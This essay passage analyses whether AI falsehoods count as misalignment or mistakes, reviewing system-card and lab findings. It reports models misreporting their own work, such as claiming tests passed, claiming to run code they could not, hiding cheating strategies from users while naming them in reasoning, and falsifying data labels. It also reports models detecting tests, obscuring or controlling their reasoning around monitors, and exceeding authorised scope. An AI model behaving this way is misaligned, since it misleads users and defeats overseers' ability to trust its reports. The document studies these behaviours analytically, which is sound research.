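Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published the best-known study of this behaviour in April 2025. It tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Human testers and AI "investigator" agents held more than 1,000 conversations with o3, and Transluce searched the transcripts with its analysis tool, Docent. o3 often described actions it had never taken, and justified them at length when challenged. Although it had no tool for running code, it claimed in 71 transcripts that it could run code on its own laptop "outside of ChatGPT" and copy the numbers into its answer. Transluce found that o1 and o3-mini also misrepresented their abilities.

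The 71 transcripts don't give a rate for ordinary use, because the testers were trying to elicit such claims. They do show that misreading a log can't be the whole explanation, since no log could have suggested a laptop. The laptop claim resembles what a programmer might write when asked how they got a number.

Transluce also pointed out that OpenAI's o-series models discarded their chain of thought after each reply, so o3 couldn't see its earlier reasoning when a user asked how it had reached an answer. o3 could still have replied that it didn't know. But its invented explanation is weaker evidence that it knowingly said something false than "all 42 tests pass" written directly below an error message.

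### What OpenAI counts as deception

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions or reported tasks as complete when they weren't. The card defines deception as a reply to the user that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. This definition doesn't require the model to know that the reply is false, so an agent that lost part of its log and filled the gap with a false claim would count as deceptive. OpenAI's deception rates are therefore not direct measures of lying.

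To measure deception, OpenAI gave models tasks they couldn't complete. Some coding tasks lacked network access or were too large to finish. In other tests, it disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors, or removed the images from questions about charts. The table compares o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5.

| Test | Deceptive replies, o3 | Deceptive replies, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle the agent cannot remove | 47% | 17% |
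| Question that needs a browsing tool, with the tool broken | 61% | 11% |
| Question about a chart, with the chart missing | 87% | 9% |

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on such tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish, so part of the improvement may be limited to familiar situations. On AbstentionBench, a public set of questions that includes ill-posed and unanswerable ones, GPT-5 declined 53% of the questions it should have, compared with 44% for o3. Answering a question about a missing chart also resembles the guessing that accuracy tests reward, and it is weaker evidence of what the model knew than a false report of an action is.

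OpenAI also used an automated monitor to read the chains of thought in a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On a separate set that OpenAI had labelled, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. Multiplying the flagged shares by 0.81 and dividing by 0.84 gives estimated deception rates of 4.6% and 2.0%. These estimates hold only if deception is about as common in real use as in the labelled set. If it is rarer, more of the flags are false alarms. The flags also cover minor faults. In the one category where GPT-5 did worse than o3, it decided not to include citations that its system prompt required, often because there was nothing relevant to cite.

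A separate test suggests that o3's false reports did not come from a general willingness to lie. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the system prompt gives the model a goal, and the model can report a false value before an audit. o3 reported the false value in no more than 1% of runs. GPT-5 did so in 3% of runs, and when the prompt pushed the goal strongly, it reported the false value in 21% of runs and defended it at the audit in 18%. o3 had misreported its coding work far more often than GPT-5 but was more honest on this test, though it was more deceptive than GPT-5 in some of Apollo's other tests.

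### Reports from newer models

In one Anthropic test, lost context is unlikely to explain a model's failure to report problems. The model receives a pre-written transcript of a coding session with several problems that a user would probably miss, such as failed tests or unimplemented features, and then answers an open-ended question about the work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, that model failed to disclose the problems 3.7% of the time. Because the model didn't do the work in the transcript, the test may miss any tendency that develops over hours of its own failed attempts.

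Another Anthropic test is closer to the narrow reading, because it checks whether a model notices a questionable step in an analysis and then reports the resulting numbers without a warning. Opus 4.8 was the first model to get a perfect score.

The most direct evidence of concealment comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Forkast reports that the institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol frequently played down or left out cheating strategies in its summaries for users, while describing the same strategies as cheating in its chain of thought. An agent that had only lost track of its work would not have described them that way in its reasoning.

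GPT-5.6 Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, does better on two honesty tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). One measures how often a model's final message after a coding task misrepresents completed actions, access to tools, verification or work still running in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol did this four times as often as Astra. It was also ten times as likely not to admit that its search tool was unavailable. On slightly updated versions of the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rates were nearly 8 and nearly 16 times, respectively, those of GPT-6 Sol, a less capable relative of Astra. OpenAI selected the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products use to prevent it, so failures should be rarer in ordinary use.

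OpenAI's more realistic comparison is harder to interpret. OpenAI took 54,218 earlier tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final turn, with another model simulating the tools. The monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour, which includes overclaiming success, in 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, where it also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information. Some of the drop may therefore come from Astra writing down less rather than misreporting less. The coding test is less affected by this because it assesses the final message.

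Apollo Research also tested Astra, using a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some follow-up questions, it repeated false claims to a human or withheld corrections. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at the earlier rate. Apollo cautions that these low rates are not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because the testing period was short and Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test (in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort).

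In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that this was because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Exceeding its authority is a different fault from misreporting, but an agent that exceeds its authority has more to leave out of its report.

### Four causes of the same false report

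An agent can falsely report "all 42 tests pass" because the test record was missing, it imitated human reports, training rewarded it for appearing finished, or it was concealing a failure. These causes can overlap. For example, training rewards can create a habit of concealment, and a lost record can give the agent an opportunity to act on it.

A model may report work that was never done because part of its context is missing. A long job can produce more text than the model can read at once, so the harness may cut the early part or replace it with a summary. If the summary reads "bug fixed, tests done", a later report that the tests passed may be consistent with everything the model can see. An investigator can check for this by comparing the full log with the text the model had when it wrote its report, then restoring the missing part and rerunning the final step. If the false claim disappears,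 the missing context probably caused it.

A model may claim that tests pass without having run them because it is imitating human reports. Programmers often end their descriptions of code changes by writing that the tests pass, and a model trained on their text can learn to do the same. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card lists deceptive text in the training data as one source of deception. o3's claim to have used a laptop also points to imitation, because a person could have done this and the model could not. If imitation is the cause, the false claim should also appear in copies of the model saved before reinforcement learning, and it should change little when the investigator replaces the error message with a successful run.

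According to the same card, models may learn in reinforcement learning to trick fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward. A grader that reads only the final message can't tell an invented test result from a real one. If this is why models report work they never did, false reports should increase during reinforcement learning and be most common on tasks where the grader couldn't check the work. GPT-5 improved after OpenAI began rewarding honest admissions, which shows that the behaviour responds to reward but not what caused it in o3.

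**Deliberate concealment.** In these cases, the model acknowledges the failure in its reasoning but hides it in its report. UK AISI's finding about GPT-5.6 Sol fits this description, as does Apollo's strong-goal test, in which GPT-5's deception typically followed explicit reasoning that the goal in its prompt overrode its default behaviour. Astra's response to the warning about harm is weaker evidence of deliberate concealment. Accidental mislabelling might become a little less common when the stakes are clear, but a fall to zero in 20,000 runs suggests that Astra could control whether it gave false labels.

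| Cause of the false report | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| The harness removed the record, and nothing in the context showed a gap | Mistake | Mistake |
| The harness marked the gap, and the model filled it with an invented result | Mistake about the tests; possibly misalignment about its own certainty | Misalignment |
| The model imitated human reports | Mistake, unless it registered the conflict with its log | Misalignment |
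| Training rewarded the model for appearing finished | Mistake, unless it registered the conflict with its log | Misalignment |
| The model's reasoning acknowledged the failure, and its report hid it | Misalignment | Misalignment |

In the first row, the cause is extrinsic because the model had no indication that the record was missing. That excuse doesn't apply if the context contains a marker such as "earlier steps omitted", because the model could have said that it couldn't confirm the result.

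The last row also offers some of the evidence about the developer's wishes that the studies of sycophancy lacked. Calling a strategy "cheating" describes it and also classifies it as forbidden. Similarly, when GPT-5 reasoned about overriding its defaults, it could only have weighed the prompt's goal against them if it had some representation of how it was otherwise supposed to behave.

Developers don't agree on how to classify the simpler cases. According to soundtech2's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), Anthropic counts pretending to have a tool as "input hallucination", along with ignoring instructions and inventing the contents of files. OpenAI's coding test counts false reports of tool access as deception. Neither label depends on evidence about what the model registered, so the same false claim could count as a hallucination at one company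 and as deception at the other.

### How far to trust written reasoning

Suppose the agent's chain of thought reads, "The test program isn't installed. The change is small, so I'll assume the tests pass." The report then claims that all 42 tests passed. The reasoning, which comes from the same run as the false claim, shows that the model had registered that no test ran, but not that it believed the tests would fail. In Bratman's terms, the model accepted that they would pass and acted on that assumption. The report is false mainly because it presents an assumption as an observation, and that distinction was available to the model in its own reasoning.

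Reasoning without such an admission is much weaker evidence of innocence. In 2025 Anthropic gave models hints to the answers of test questions and checked whether their reasoning mentioned the hints they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. When the hint suggested unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% and 19%. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

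Written reasoning may also be becoming less useful as evidence. OpenAI found that Astra tends to write shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty. Astra also controls them better, following users' instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. One prompt asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model not to think about the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning, then answered correctly.

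OpenAI takes some comfort from finding no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning in unrelated text. If a harmful task needs written reasoning, a monitor should then be able to read it. But writing "all 42 tests pass" after a failed command takes almost no reasoning, so a false report is among the easiest forms of misbehaviour to produce without leaving reasoning for a monitor to read.

The wording of the reasoning can also obscure what the model recognized. In tests with impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary restructuring, while GPT-5.6 Sol more explicitly called it a way around the rule. OpenAI says Astra's wording isn't necessarily deliberate obfuscation and fits an increase in motivated reasoning. If so, a model could become harder to judge misaligned on the narrow reading by learning to describe its shortcuts more favorably. The log would be unchanged,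 which is a good reason to judge such a report by the log as well as the reasoning.

A written admission can mislead too. A comment on *Why is o1 so deceptive*, a 2024 forum post about an early OpenAI reasoning model, suggests that training can fit the reasoning to the output rather than the reverse. The written plan would then be a rationalisation, and deleting it might leave the false report unchanged. An investigator can test for this by editing the plan and letting the model continue. A model that suspects a test may also write a plan it would not follow elsewhere, and Astra often mentioned this possibility in its reasoning.

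How developers train a model affects what its reasoning can prove. If they penalise reasoning that mentions cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. Anthropic states in its card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it continued not to train on the chain of thought. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it did no significant direct grading of Astra's reasoning, and has not fully explained why Astra controls its reasoning so much better than earlier models.

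### What remains of the ordinary error

When an agent acknowledges in its reasoning that no tests ran, then reports that they all passed, the case for knowing falsehood is stronger than in any of the earlier examples. The fact, the acknowledgement and the false claim are all in the record of one run, where people can read them. A sceptic can still doubt that a model *believes* anything, but that doubt would apply to every case, and "knowingly" could then never describe a model.

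Most published rates cover a much wider group of replies. If a coding agent claims a result but did not acknowledge the failure while reasoning, it may have misread its log or followed a familiar pattern. It may also have worded its report loosely. An agent that reads through its changes and finds no fault may write that it "verified" them, and a user may think it ran the tests. A human colleague could honestly make the same bad report.

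After a model falsely reports that "all 42 tests pass", it may treat that as an established result in later steps, especially if the harness removes the failed command from the context and keeps the summary. So the model could make the false claim knowingly at first and repeat it sincerely later. Apollo's audits show that a model will often defend a false value when questioned, but this is good evidence that the model knows the value is false only if the original facts are still in the context.

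Investigators could use the logs to test the ordinary-error account. As with sycophancy, honest errors shouldn't all lean one way, so a careless agent should sometimes report that tests failed when they passed, or that it skipped a step it had completed. But even if nearly all the false reports made the work look better than it was, that would not show whether the model knew they were false. It could have picked up the habit by imitating human reports, which tend to describe finished work, or from graders, who tend to reward it. To find out whether it knew, an investigator would still need the agent's reasoning, or its answer when asked, just before the report, whether the tests had run.

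## The cases compared, and other ways to file them

The table compares the seven cases. A "signal" here is anything in the model's activations, answers or written reasoning that tracked the truth, the model's uncertainty or the failure of its task.

| Case | What the model registered | Evidence | Did the signal affect the output? | Where the cause lies | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
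| Agreeing with a wrong fact | Falsehood, on average across prompts | Attention heads and probes in open models | Yes in some models, but nobody has tested the agreeing replies alone | Deference learned in training | Unsettled: misalignment if the model overrode the signal, mistake if it had none | Misalignment |
| Approval-seeking | Nothing about any one reply | Human ratings and saved copies from different stages of training | No truth signal to test | Training text, example answers and ratings | Mistake | Misalignment |
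| GPT-4o's praise | Mostly nothing that could be false | OpenAI's account and users' posts | Unknown | Reward signals, perhaps also the system message | Mistake, provisionally | Misalignment |
| Invented citations | Uncertainty about unfamiliar names; little about false details of real things | Probes in open models, repeated questions | It affects refusals, but nobody has tested it on invented citations | Gaps in what the model learned, and a habit of answering anyway | Mistake about the reference, possibly misalignment about certainty | Misalignment |
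| Guessing | Uncertainty, at least in larger models | Scores with and without a stated penalty | Partly, and more when the prompt stated a penalty | Facts missing from the training text, tests that reward guessing | Mistake | Misalignment |
| Sales talk | Probably falsehood, since the prompt held the facts | A separate yes-or-no question | Weakly, and less after preference training | A reward from shoppers who could not see the list | Misalignment if the assistant lied, otherwise mistake | Misalignment, if the developer did not want the claim |
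| Reporting work never done | Falsehood, where the reasoning acknowledges the failure | Logs and written reasoning | Apparently, where the report hides what the reasoning admits | Imitation, rewards for appearing finished, or a missing record | Misalignment where the reasoning admits the failure, otherwise usually mistake | Misalignment, unless the harness removed the record without a trace |

### Where the two readings disagree

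On the broad reading, all seven cases are misalignment, except for variants in which the cause lay outside the model. On the narrow reading, the only variant that is clearly misalignment is the one in which an agent acknowledges in its reasoning that no tests ran, then reports that they passed.

The readings classify approval-seeking, GPT-4o's praise and guessing differently. They also classify invented citations differently, except perhaps for how certain the model made itself sound. For the wrong fact and the sales talk, the classification under the narrow reading depends on what the model registered while it wrote a particular reply, which nobody has measured. The readings give the same classification for the agent that hid a failure, the agent whose harness silently removed the record, and the model that repeated a false document it had been told to rely on. In all three cases, an investigator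 with the full record can find the cause without looking inside the network.

This is a reason to be careful with the narrow ways of classifying these cases. The truth about Australia's capital was only in the model's weights, the shop's product list was in the prompt, and the agent's failed command was in its log and sometimes in its reasoning. The evidence that the model knew gets stronger in that order, but perhaps only because researchers can read a log more easily than a network. A model that agrees that Sydney is the capital could register the falsehood as clearly as an agent registers its failed tests. People who judge by the available evidence may therefore classify agents' harms as misalignment and chatbots' harms as mistakes partly because agents leave more written evidence.

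### The same sentence, filed twice

Suppose two users tell the same model, in slightly different words, that Sydney is Australia's capital. The model agrees with both but registers the error in only one run. Both users are left with the same false belief, and neither can tell whether their reply counts as misalignment or a mistake under the narrow reading.

The developer has a better chance, because it can run a saved conversation through the same weights again and read the activations. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model. The developer would still need a reliable probe, and Pandey's best ones fell short of what a working monitor needs. If people treat an unmeasured harm as a mistake by default, a developer can get the milder label by not checking the activations.

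A hypothetical case in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* shows a deeper problem with the narrow reading. A developer trains an AI system to trade shares, rewarding it for making money and penalising it only when someone catches it insider trading. This rewards undetected fraud, and may select a system that "honestly" believes its trades were legitimate, perhaps because it has forgotten the fraud. On the narrow reading, that system makes a mistake, while one that remembers the fraud is misaligned. Training that teaches a model to deceive itself would then produce the less serious failure. GPT-6 Astra's tendency to describe workarounds as ordinary restructuring may be a mild version of such self-deception.

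### How little "knowingly" does on the broad reading

The broad reading solves the share-trading problem by changing what "know" means. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this a "very expansive notion" of knowing, and compares what a model "knows" in this sense with a person's unconscious biases, which the person may be unable to describe. In another of its examples, an algorithm rejects more loan applicants from a minority group because some part of it responds to their protected status. That counts as misalignment, but few people would say that a loan officer with an unconscious bias *knowingly* discriminated.

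On this reading, how a case is classified depends on whether its cause lies in the model or its training, and on whether the designers would endorse that cause. Removing the word "knowingly" from the definition would not change any entry in the table's last column.

DeepMind's own example of a mistake also fits the definition poorly. In it, an AI system takes a sarcastic remark for serious advice and suggests adding glue to make cheese stick to pizza. The model in the funeral example lacked a fact about its surroundings, but this system had the sarcastic text and failed to recognise the sarcasm. That failure is a property of the model that no designer would endorse, so it looks like an intrinsic reason.

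A defender could answer that an intrinsic reason has to be one the model could in principle predict, and that a model with no grasp of sarcasm couldn't predict this one. DeepMind's researchers say that mistakes come from a lack of capabilities or information. But this answer would change how we classify other cases. The small models that Moon tested couldn't decline at the right threshold, so their guesses might count as mistakes. So might false quotations from real court decisions, if little in the network marks them as wrong. However, the definition also counts reasons that lie in the training process, and every false association has a cause there. A literal reading therefore makes the glue case misalignment, while a looser reading leaves several of the seven cases open.

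The endorsement condition can also give different results for the same reply, depending on how someone describes the cause. Suppose a model gives a wrong date that it learned from one unreliable web page. It is true both that the model repeated what its training text said and that it repeated an error from an unreliable page. Its designers would probably endorse the first description, but they wouldn't endorse the second.

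### The defence that the areas group remedies

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* answers some of these complaints. It divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, with the caveat that "this is not a categorization", because the areas overlap and don't cover everything. The areas are meant to group harms that respond to similar mitigations, so two identical outputs can reasonably land in different areas. Better information would help a model that says Australia's capital is Sydney because it never learned the answer, but a model that says so to agree with the user needs a different incentive. An invented citation can belong to two areas, as a mistake about the decision and as misalignment about the model's certainty.

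The defence also gives the broad line a practical meaning. DeepMind's researchers argue that someone can assess misalignment on a given input by examining the model alone, while finding a mistake requires looking at the wider setting. An investigator with the weights and the prompt could reproduce the reply about Sydney and study its cause, but could not have learned about the funeral by examining the model.

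Their idea of "informed oversight" suggests a finer distinction. An overseer who knew everything the model "knew" when it produced an output, and who always judged correctly whether to endorse it, could rule out misalignment. When a model invents a legal decision between unknown parties, such an overseer could see that the names were unfamiliar and reject the citation. When a model attaches a false quotation to a famous decision, the overseer might find only a strong association, and would need the decision itself to catch the error. The invented decision then looks like misalignment and the false quotation like a mistake, even though both are misalignment under the literal definition. The distinction is imperfect, because an overseer who also knew that the model never checks its quotations might reject them all.

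Overlapping areas are less useful to someone who has to assign each harm to one category, such as a regulator counting incidents. The labels also imply different things about the AI. In DeepMind's overview, the key driver of misalignment is that "the AI is an adversary", and the key driver of mistakes is that the real world is complex. Neither describes a model that praises a soggy cereal cafe. DeepMind's focus on severe harm doesn't excuse the poor fit, because it presents the areas as applying to harms from AI in general.

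### Filing by what the system is trying to do

An older definition of misalignment concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what we want, and misaligned if it isn't. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges can still be aligned if it was trying to buy what the person wanted.

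If the model agreed about Sydney because it thought the user wanted agreement, its reply resembles the apples case, because the model was trying to help but misjudged the user, who had asked whether the claim was correct. If the model was aiming for a high rating and would have agreed whatever the user wanted, it was misaligned. The truth signal doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because a model could register that Sydney is wrong and still believe that the user would rather hear "yes".

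A lawyer who asks a model for a supporting decision wants a real one. If the model tries to recall one and fails, it is aligned but not very capable. If it is only trying to produce text that looks like a legal brief, it isn't trying to do what the lawyer wants, so on this definition it would be misaligned even if it didn't know the decision was invented.

Christiano's definition doesn't depend on what the model knew, but it does depend on what the model was trying to do, which may be harder to determine. Critics have also asked where to draw the line between being wrong about a user's wishes and pursuing something else. A model whose mistakes about users' wishes nearly always earn it approval is close to that line.

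### Filing by what the model could have done

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which describes OpenAI's early code-writing model Codex, tried to make Christiano's idea measurable. The researchers wanted to detect problems that wouldn't improve, or might get worse, as models became more capable. They found it unclear whether a model like Codex has intentions, but thought it was better described as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to help the user.

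Under their test, a model is intent misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, and it is capable both of producing A and of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. A model counts as capable of a behaviour if prompting, or fine-tuning on far less data than was used in pretraining, can bring it out, or if the model can solve a problem that requires it. The researchers offer the test as a set of sufficient conditions for misalignment and say in a footnote that the definition has "various problems and subtleties".

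To apply the test, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each of 30 programming problems. They then gave Codex new problems, preceded by three correct solutions, three buggy ones or none. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. The researchers concluded that Codex was misaligned, because it could write better code and, they assumed, could easily learn to recognise the instruction.

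"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" considers the objection that Codex couldn't write good code after bad examples because the input was unfamiliar. It judges this unlikely, since Codex was trained on public code from GitHub, which contains many similar bugs.

The Sydney reply fairly clearly counts as misalignment under this test. The model can produce "Canberra", as its answer to the neutral question shows. That answer is good evidence of ability, though it was weak evidence of what the model registered in the other conversation. Pandey nearly eliminated sycophancy in Mistral with the kind of light fine-tuning the test allows, which weakens the objection, also possible for Codex, that the user's opinion disrupts the model's recall. The model can presumably also tell a user who wants a fact from one who wants a wrong option for a quiz. On questions the model can't answer even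 when asked neutrally, the test gives no grounds for calling its agreement misalignment.

Whether an invented court decision counts as misalignment depends on the model. A model that has learned no decision on the point should admit that, but the lawyer still wants a citation when it would be real, so the model has to be able to tell fake citations from real ones. Agrawal and colleagues found that GPT-4 could do this fairly well for scholarly references, while a small Llama 2 model did it badly. The same invention could therefore be misalignment in GPT-4 and an ordinary error in the small model. Under the test, an invented birthday would likewise be easier to excuse in a weak model than in GPT-5, which declined more sensibly once the prompt stated a penalty.

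I think this test is the most useful of the alternatives for the seven cases, because outsiders can apply much of it to a closed model by varying the prompt. But it also counts careless slips as misalignment. The shop assistant that compared two oven prices wrongly would be misaligned under the 2021 test if it can usually compare prices correctly. The researchers also don't say how reliable an ability has to be before it counts.

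These definitions also differ over whose wishes matter. The 2021 test uses the user's, Christiano's definition usually uses an operator's, and DeepMind's criterion uses the developer's. These wishes usually coincide, but they conflict in the case of the assistant prompted to sell a car that misfires. The buyer wants to hear how serious the fault is, and the dealer wants a sale. If the assistant plays down the misfires, it can be misaligned with the buyer but aligned with the dealer. It may also be misaligned with the developer, if the developer has published rules that forbid misleading the buyer.

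### Filing by the output

Official schemes mostly don't refer to the model's inner state. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a generative AI profile from the US standards institute NIST, lists confabulation as one of twelve risks. It defines confabulation as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. The definition doesn't depend on what the model knew, and it includes output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the model's earlier statements.

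An invented court decision fits NIST's definition of confabulation exactly, and NIST mentions made-up citations that seem to support an answer. The Sydney reply also fits because it is confident and false, although the user supplied the falsehood and the model only endorsed it. So do a shop assistant's false claim about a quick-start button and an agent's false report that all 42 tests passed. o3's claim to have run code on a laptop resembles NIST's example of a model that falsely asserts it is human. That claim is deception by OpenAI's definition and "input hallucination" by Anthropic's. Anyone who can check the facts can apply the confabulation label without access to the model's weights or reasoning.

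NIST's definition of confabulation puts very different failures under one label. NIST explains confabulation as a natural result of training models to approximate the statistical patterns in text. That explains an invented citation well, but it doesn't explain why a model that can name the right capital changes its answer when a user disagrees. The definition also misses lucky guesses, such as a made-up case name that happens to belong to a real decision.

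None of NIST's twelve risks is specifically about flattery. The nearest is "Human-AI Configuration", which covers over-reliance on AI and emotional entanglement with it. In a footnote, NIST suggests one way to group the risks further, with confabulation under technical malfunctions and Human-AI Configuration under misuse by humans. That grouping would count a user's dependence on GPT-4o's praise as misuse. It seems wrong to attribute the problem to the user when the company's reward had encouraged the praise. NIST does say that organisations can group the risks differently and that some risks cut across the groups.

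*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division, sorting risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Malfunctions include both reliability problems and possible loss of control. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the reliability problems include fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice, and no combination of current methods eliminates them.

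Under this scheme, the invented decision is a reliability problem, and the Sydney reply most naturally is too. The scheme's broadest category would include both even if the model had registered the falsehood, since that category doesn't separate knowing errors from innocent ones. An agent that hides failed tests is harder to place, because it has given unreliable information but concealment also makes a system harder to control.

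These two kinds of malfunction may change differently as models improve. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that hallucinations have become less common, while some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Fewer visible errors are therefore weaker evidence that models also conceal less.

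## What each filing leads developers to do

Google DeepMind groups harms by which remedies work on them, so a filing is useful only if it helps a developer decide what to do next. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* names four remedies for mistakes. The main one is to make the system more capable, because mistakes come from a lack of capabilities or information. Developers can also keep AI out of settings where a few actions could cause severe harm, such as decisions to use nuclear weapons, which the leaders of the US and China have affirmed that humans should control. They can add a "shield", a separate system that verifies each action before it takes effect, as engineers did with an AI system that cooled data centres. Or they can release a system in stages and raise the stakes as they find and fix problems, as makers of self-driving cars do.

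For misalignment, DeepMind proposes two lines of defence. The first is to train a model that pursues the intended goal. "Amplified oversight" uses AI to help people judge outputs they couldn't judge alone, for example by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work to a human. "Robust training" looks for inputs on which the model still behaves badly and trains on those too. In the second, developers assume that this training failed and treat the model like an employee they don't trust. They limit what it can access, and a monitor that uses little compute screens its outputs and passes suspicious ones to a monitor that uses more. Interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, would strengthen both lines by exposing a model's reasons, but DeepMind concedes that it can't yet be used this way.

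DeepMind wrote this advice for severe harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity, and it doesn't count harm that happens regularly as severe. For most other risks it recommends an "observe and mitigate" strategy, in which developers release in stages, watch for problems and fix them. Flattery and invented citations happen every day, so by DeepMind's criteria this strategy fits most cases of both, whether they are labeled misalignment or mistakes.

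### Learning what the system "knew"

The remedies for misalignment rely on informed oversight. This is DeepMind's idea that an overseer who knew everything the system "knew" could reject any output whose cause the designers wouldn't endorse.

Suppose a system proposes a plan with harmful side effects, and the overseer asks it to describe them. The overseer can reject the plan if the answer is honest, and if it isn't, the concealment shows up in the system's internal processing, where an overseer with enough access could find it.

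Informed oversight doesn't cover mistakes. If a system designs a new compound with destructive properties that nothing in the system predicts, an overseer who knew everything in the system could still approve the compound.

An overseer can try to learn what a model "knew" by asking it, reading its written reasoning or reading its activations. If the model invents a legal decision, the overseer might ask it, "Do you recall this case?", or use a probe to check whether its activations represented the name as unfamiliar. Whether informed oversight works depends on how reliable these sources are.

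### One invented citation, filed twice

Suppose a lawyer asks a model for a court decision on a point of law, and the model invents one. Whether the developer files this as misalignment or as a mistake changes most of what it does next. DeepMind doesn't assign remedies to teams, so the last row is a guess about how a company might divide the work.

| | Filed as a mistake | Filed as misalignment |
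|---|---|---|
| Question for the developer | What information or ability did the model lack? | What did the model register, and why did it write the citation anyway? |
| Work | Connect the model to a database of decisions and look up each citation before the lawyer sees it | Reward admissions of ignorance, search for prompts that provoke inventions, and monitor the unfamiliarity signal |
| Test of success | Citations exist and support the point | The model admits ignorance whenever its own signals mark a name as unfamiliar, even on subjects outside its training |
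| Likely team | Search and legal products | Alignment, interpretability and later-stage training |

A developer could pass either test and fail the other. Even if a lookup removes every invented case, the model is just as prone to invent one when the lookup is off. A model that always admits when it doesn't recognize a case could still attribute a false quotation to a famous decision.

To compare the two kinds of work, suppose a model gives 100 citations, of which 70 are right, 20 name decisions that don't exist and 10 attach a false quotation to a real decision. Looking up each name removes the 20 nonexistent decisions. To estimate the effect of training the model to refuse, we can use Cheang and colleagues' refusal rates for Llama-3-8B: 82% for unfamiliar subjects, 28% for errors from strong associations and 29.5% for questions it had been answering correctly.

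| Remedy | Right | Invented decision | False quotation | Share of remaining citations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 20 | 10 | 30% |
| Look up each decision | 70 | 0 | 10 | 12.5% |
| Train the model to refuse | 49 | 4 | 7 | 18% |
| Both | 49 | 0 | 7 | 13% |

The numbers are only illustrative, since Llama-3-8B is a small model and a false quotation may not behave like an error from a strong association. Still, they show why a simple check can work better than changing the model, even if the model "knew". But the check requires a complete list of real decisions, and many claims have no such list. For an invented detail in the biography of a little-known person, refusal may be the only remedy.

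### What scale and search have fixed

If these harms are mistakes, more capable models should make fewer of them. This is partly true of invented facts, since GPT-4 invented a smaller share of its scholarly titles than GPT-3 did. But greater knowledge doesn't determine what a model does when it lacks an answer. In the February 2026 test by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro got far more questions right than Claude Opus 4.5 but a similar share wrong. Gemini gave a wrong answer to nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly, while Claude declined to answer about half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

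The evidence that scale helps is weaker for sycophancy and other falsehoods under pressure. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts the belief it states otherwise. MASK's main finding was that honesty does not improve with scale, according to the newsletter post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*. The post adds that results have been reported for only a few newer frontier models, so the finding may be out of date.

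The more recent *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) gave models various incentives, including a user's mistaken opinion, to contradict what they had said when asked neutrally. Larger models generally lied less, but not always. Qwen3-235B lied in 20.1% of cases and the smaller Qwen3-80B in 23.8%, but GPT-OSS-120B lied in 41.7% and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 25.6%. Hopkins and colleagues infer that training matters about as much as scale. Llama-3.3-70B supports this, because it agreed with wrong users far less often than Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same base weights.

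Developers who treat a false answer as a mistake may also add search tools to supply missing information. Search helps when the model lacks the fact, though the legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues studied still hallucinated. It can't be expected to help when the model already has the fact. The shop assistants had the product list in their prompts and still told customers that products had features they lacked.

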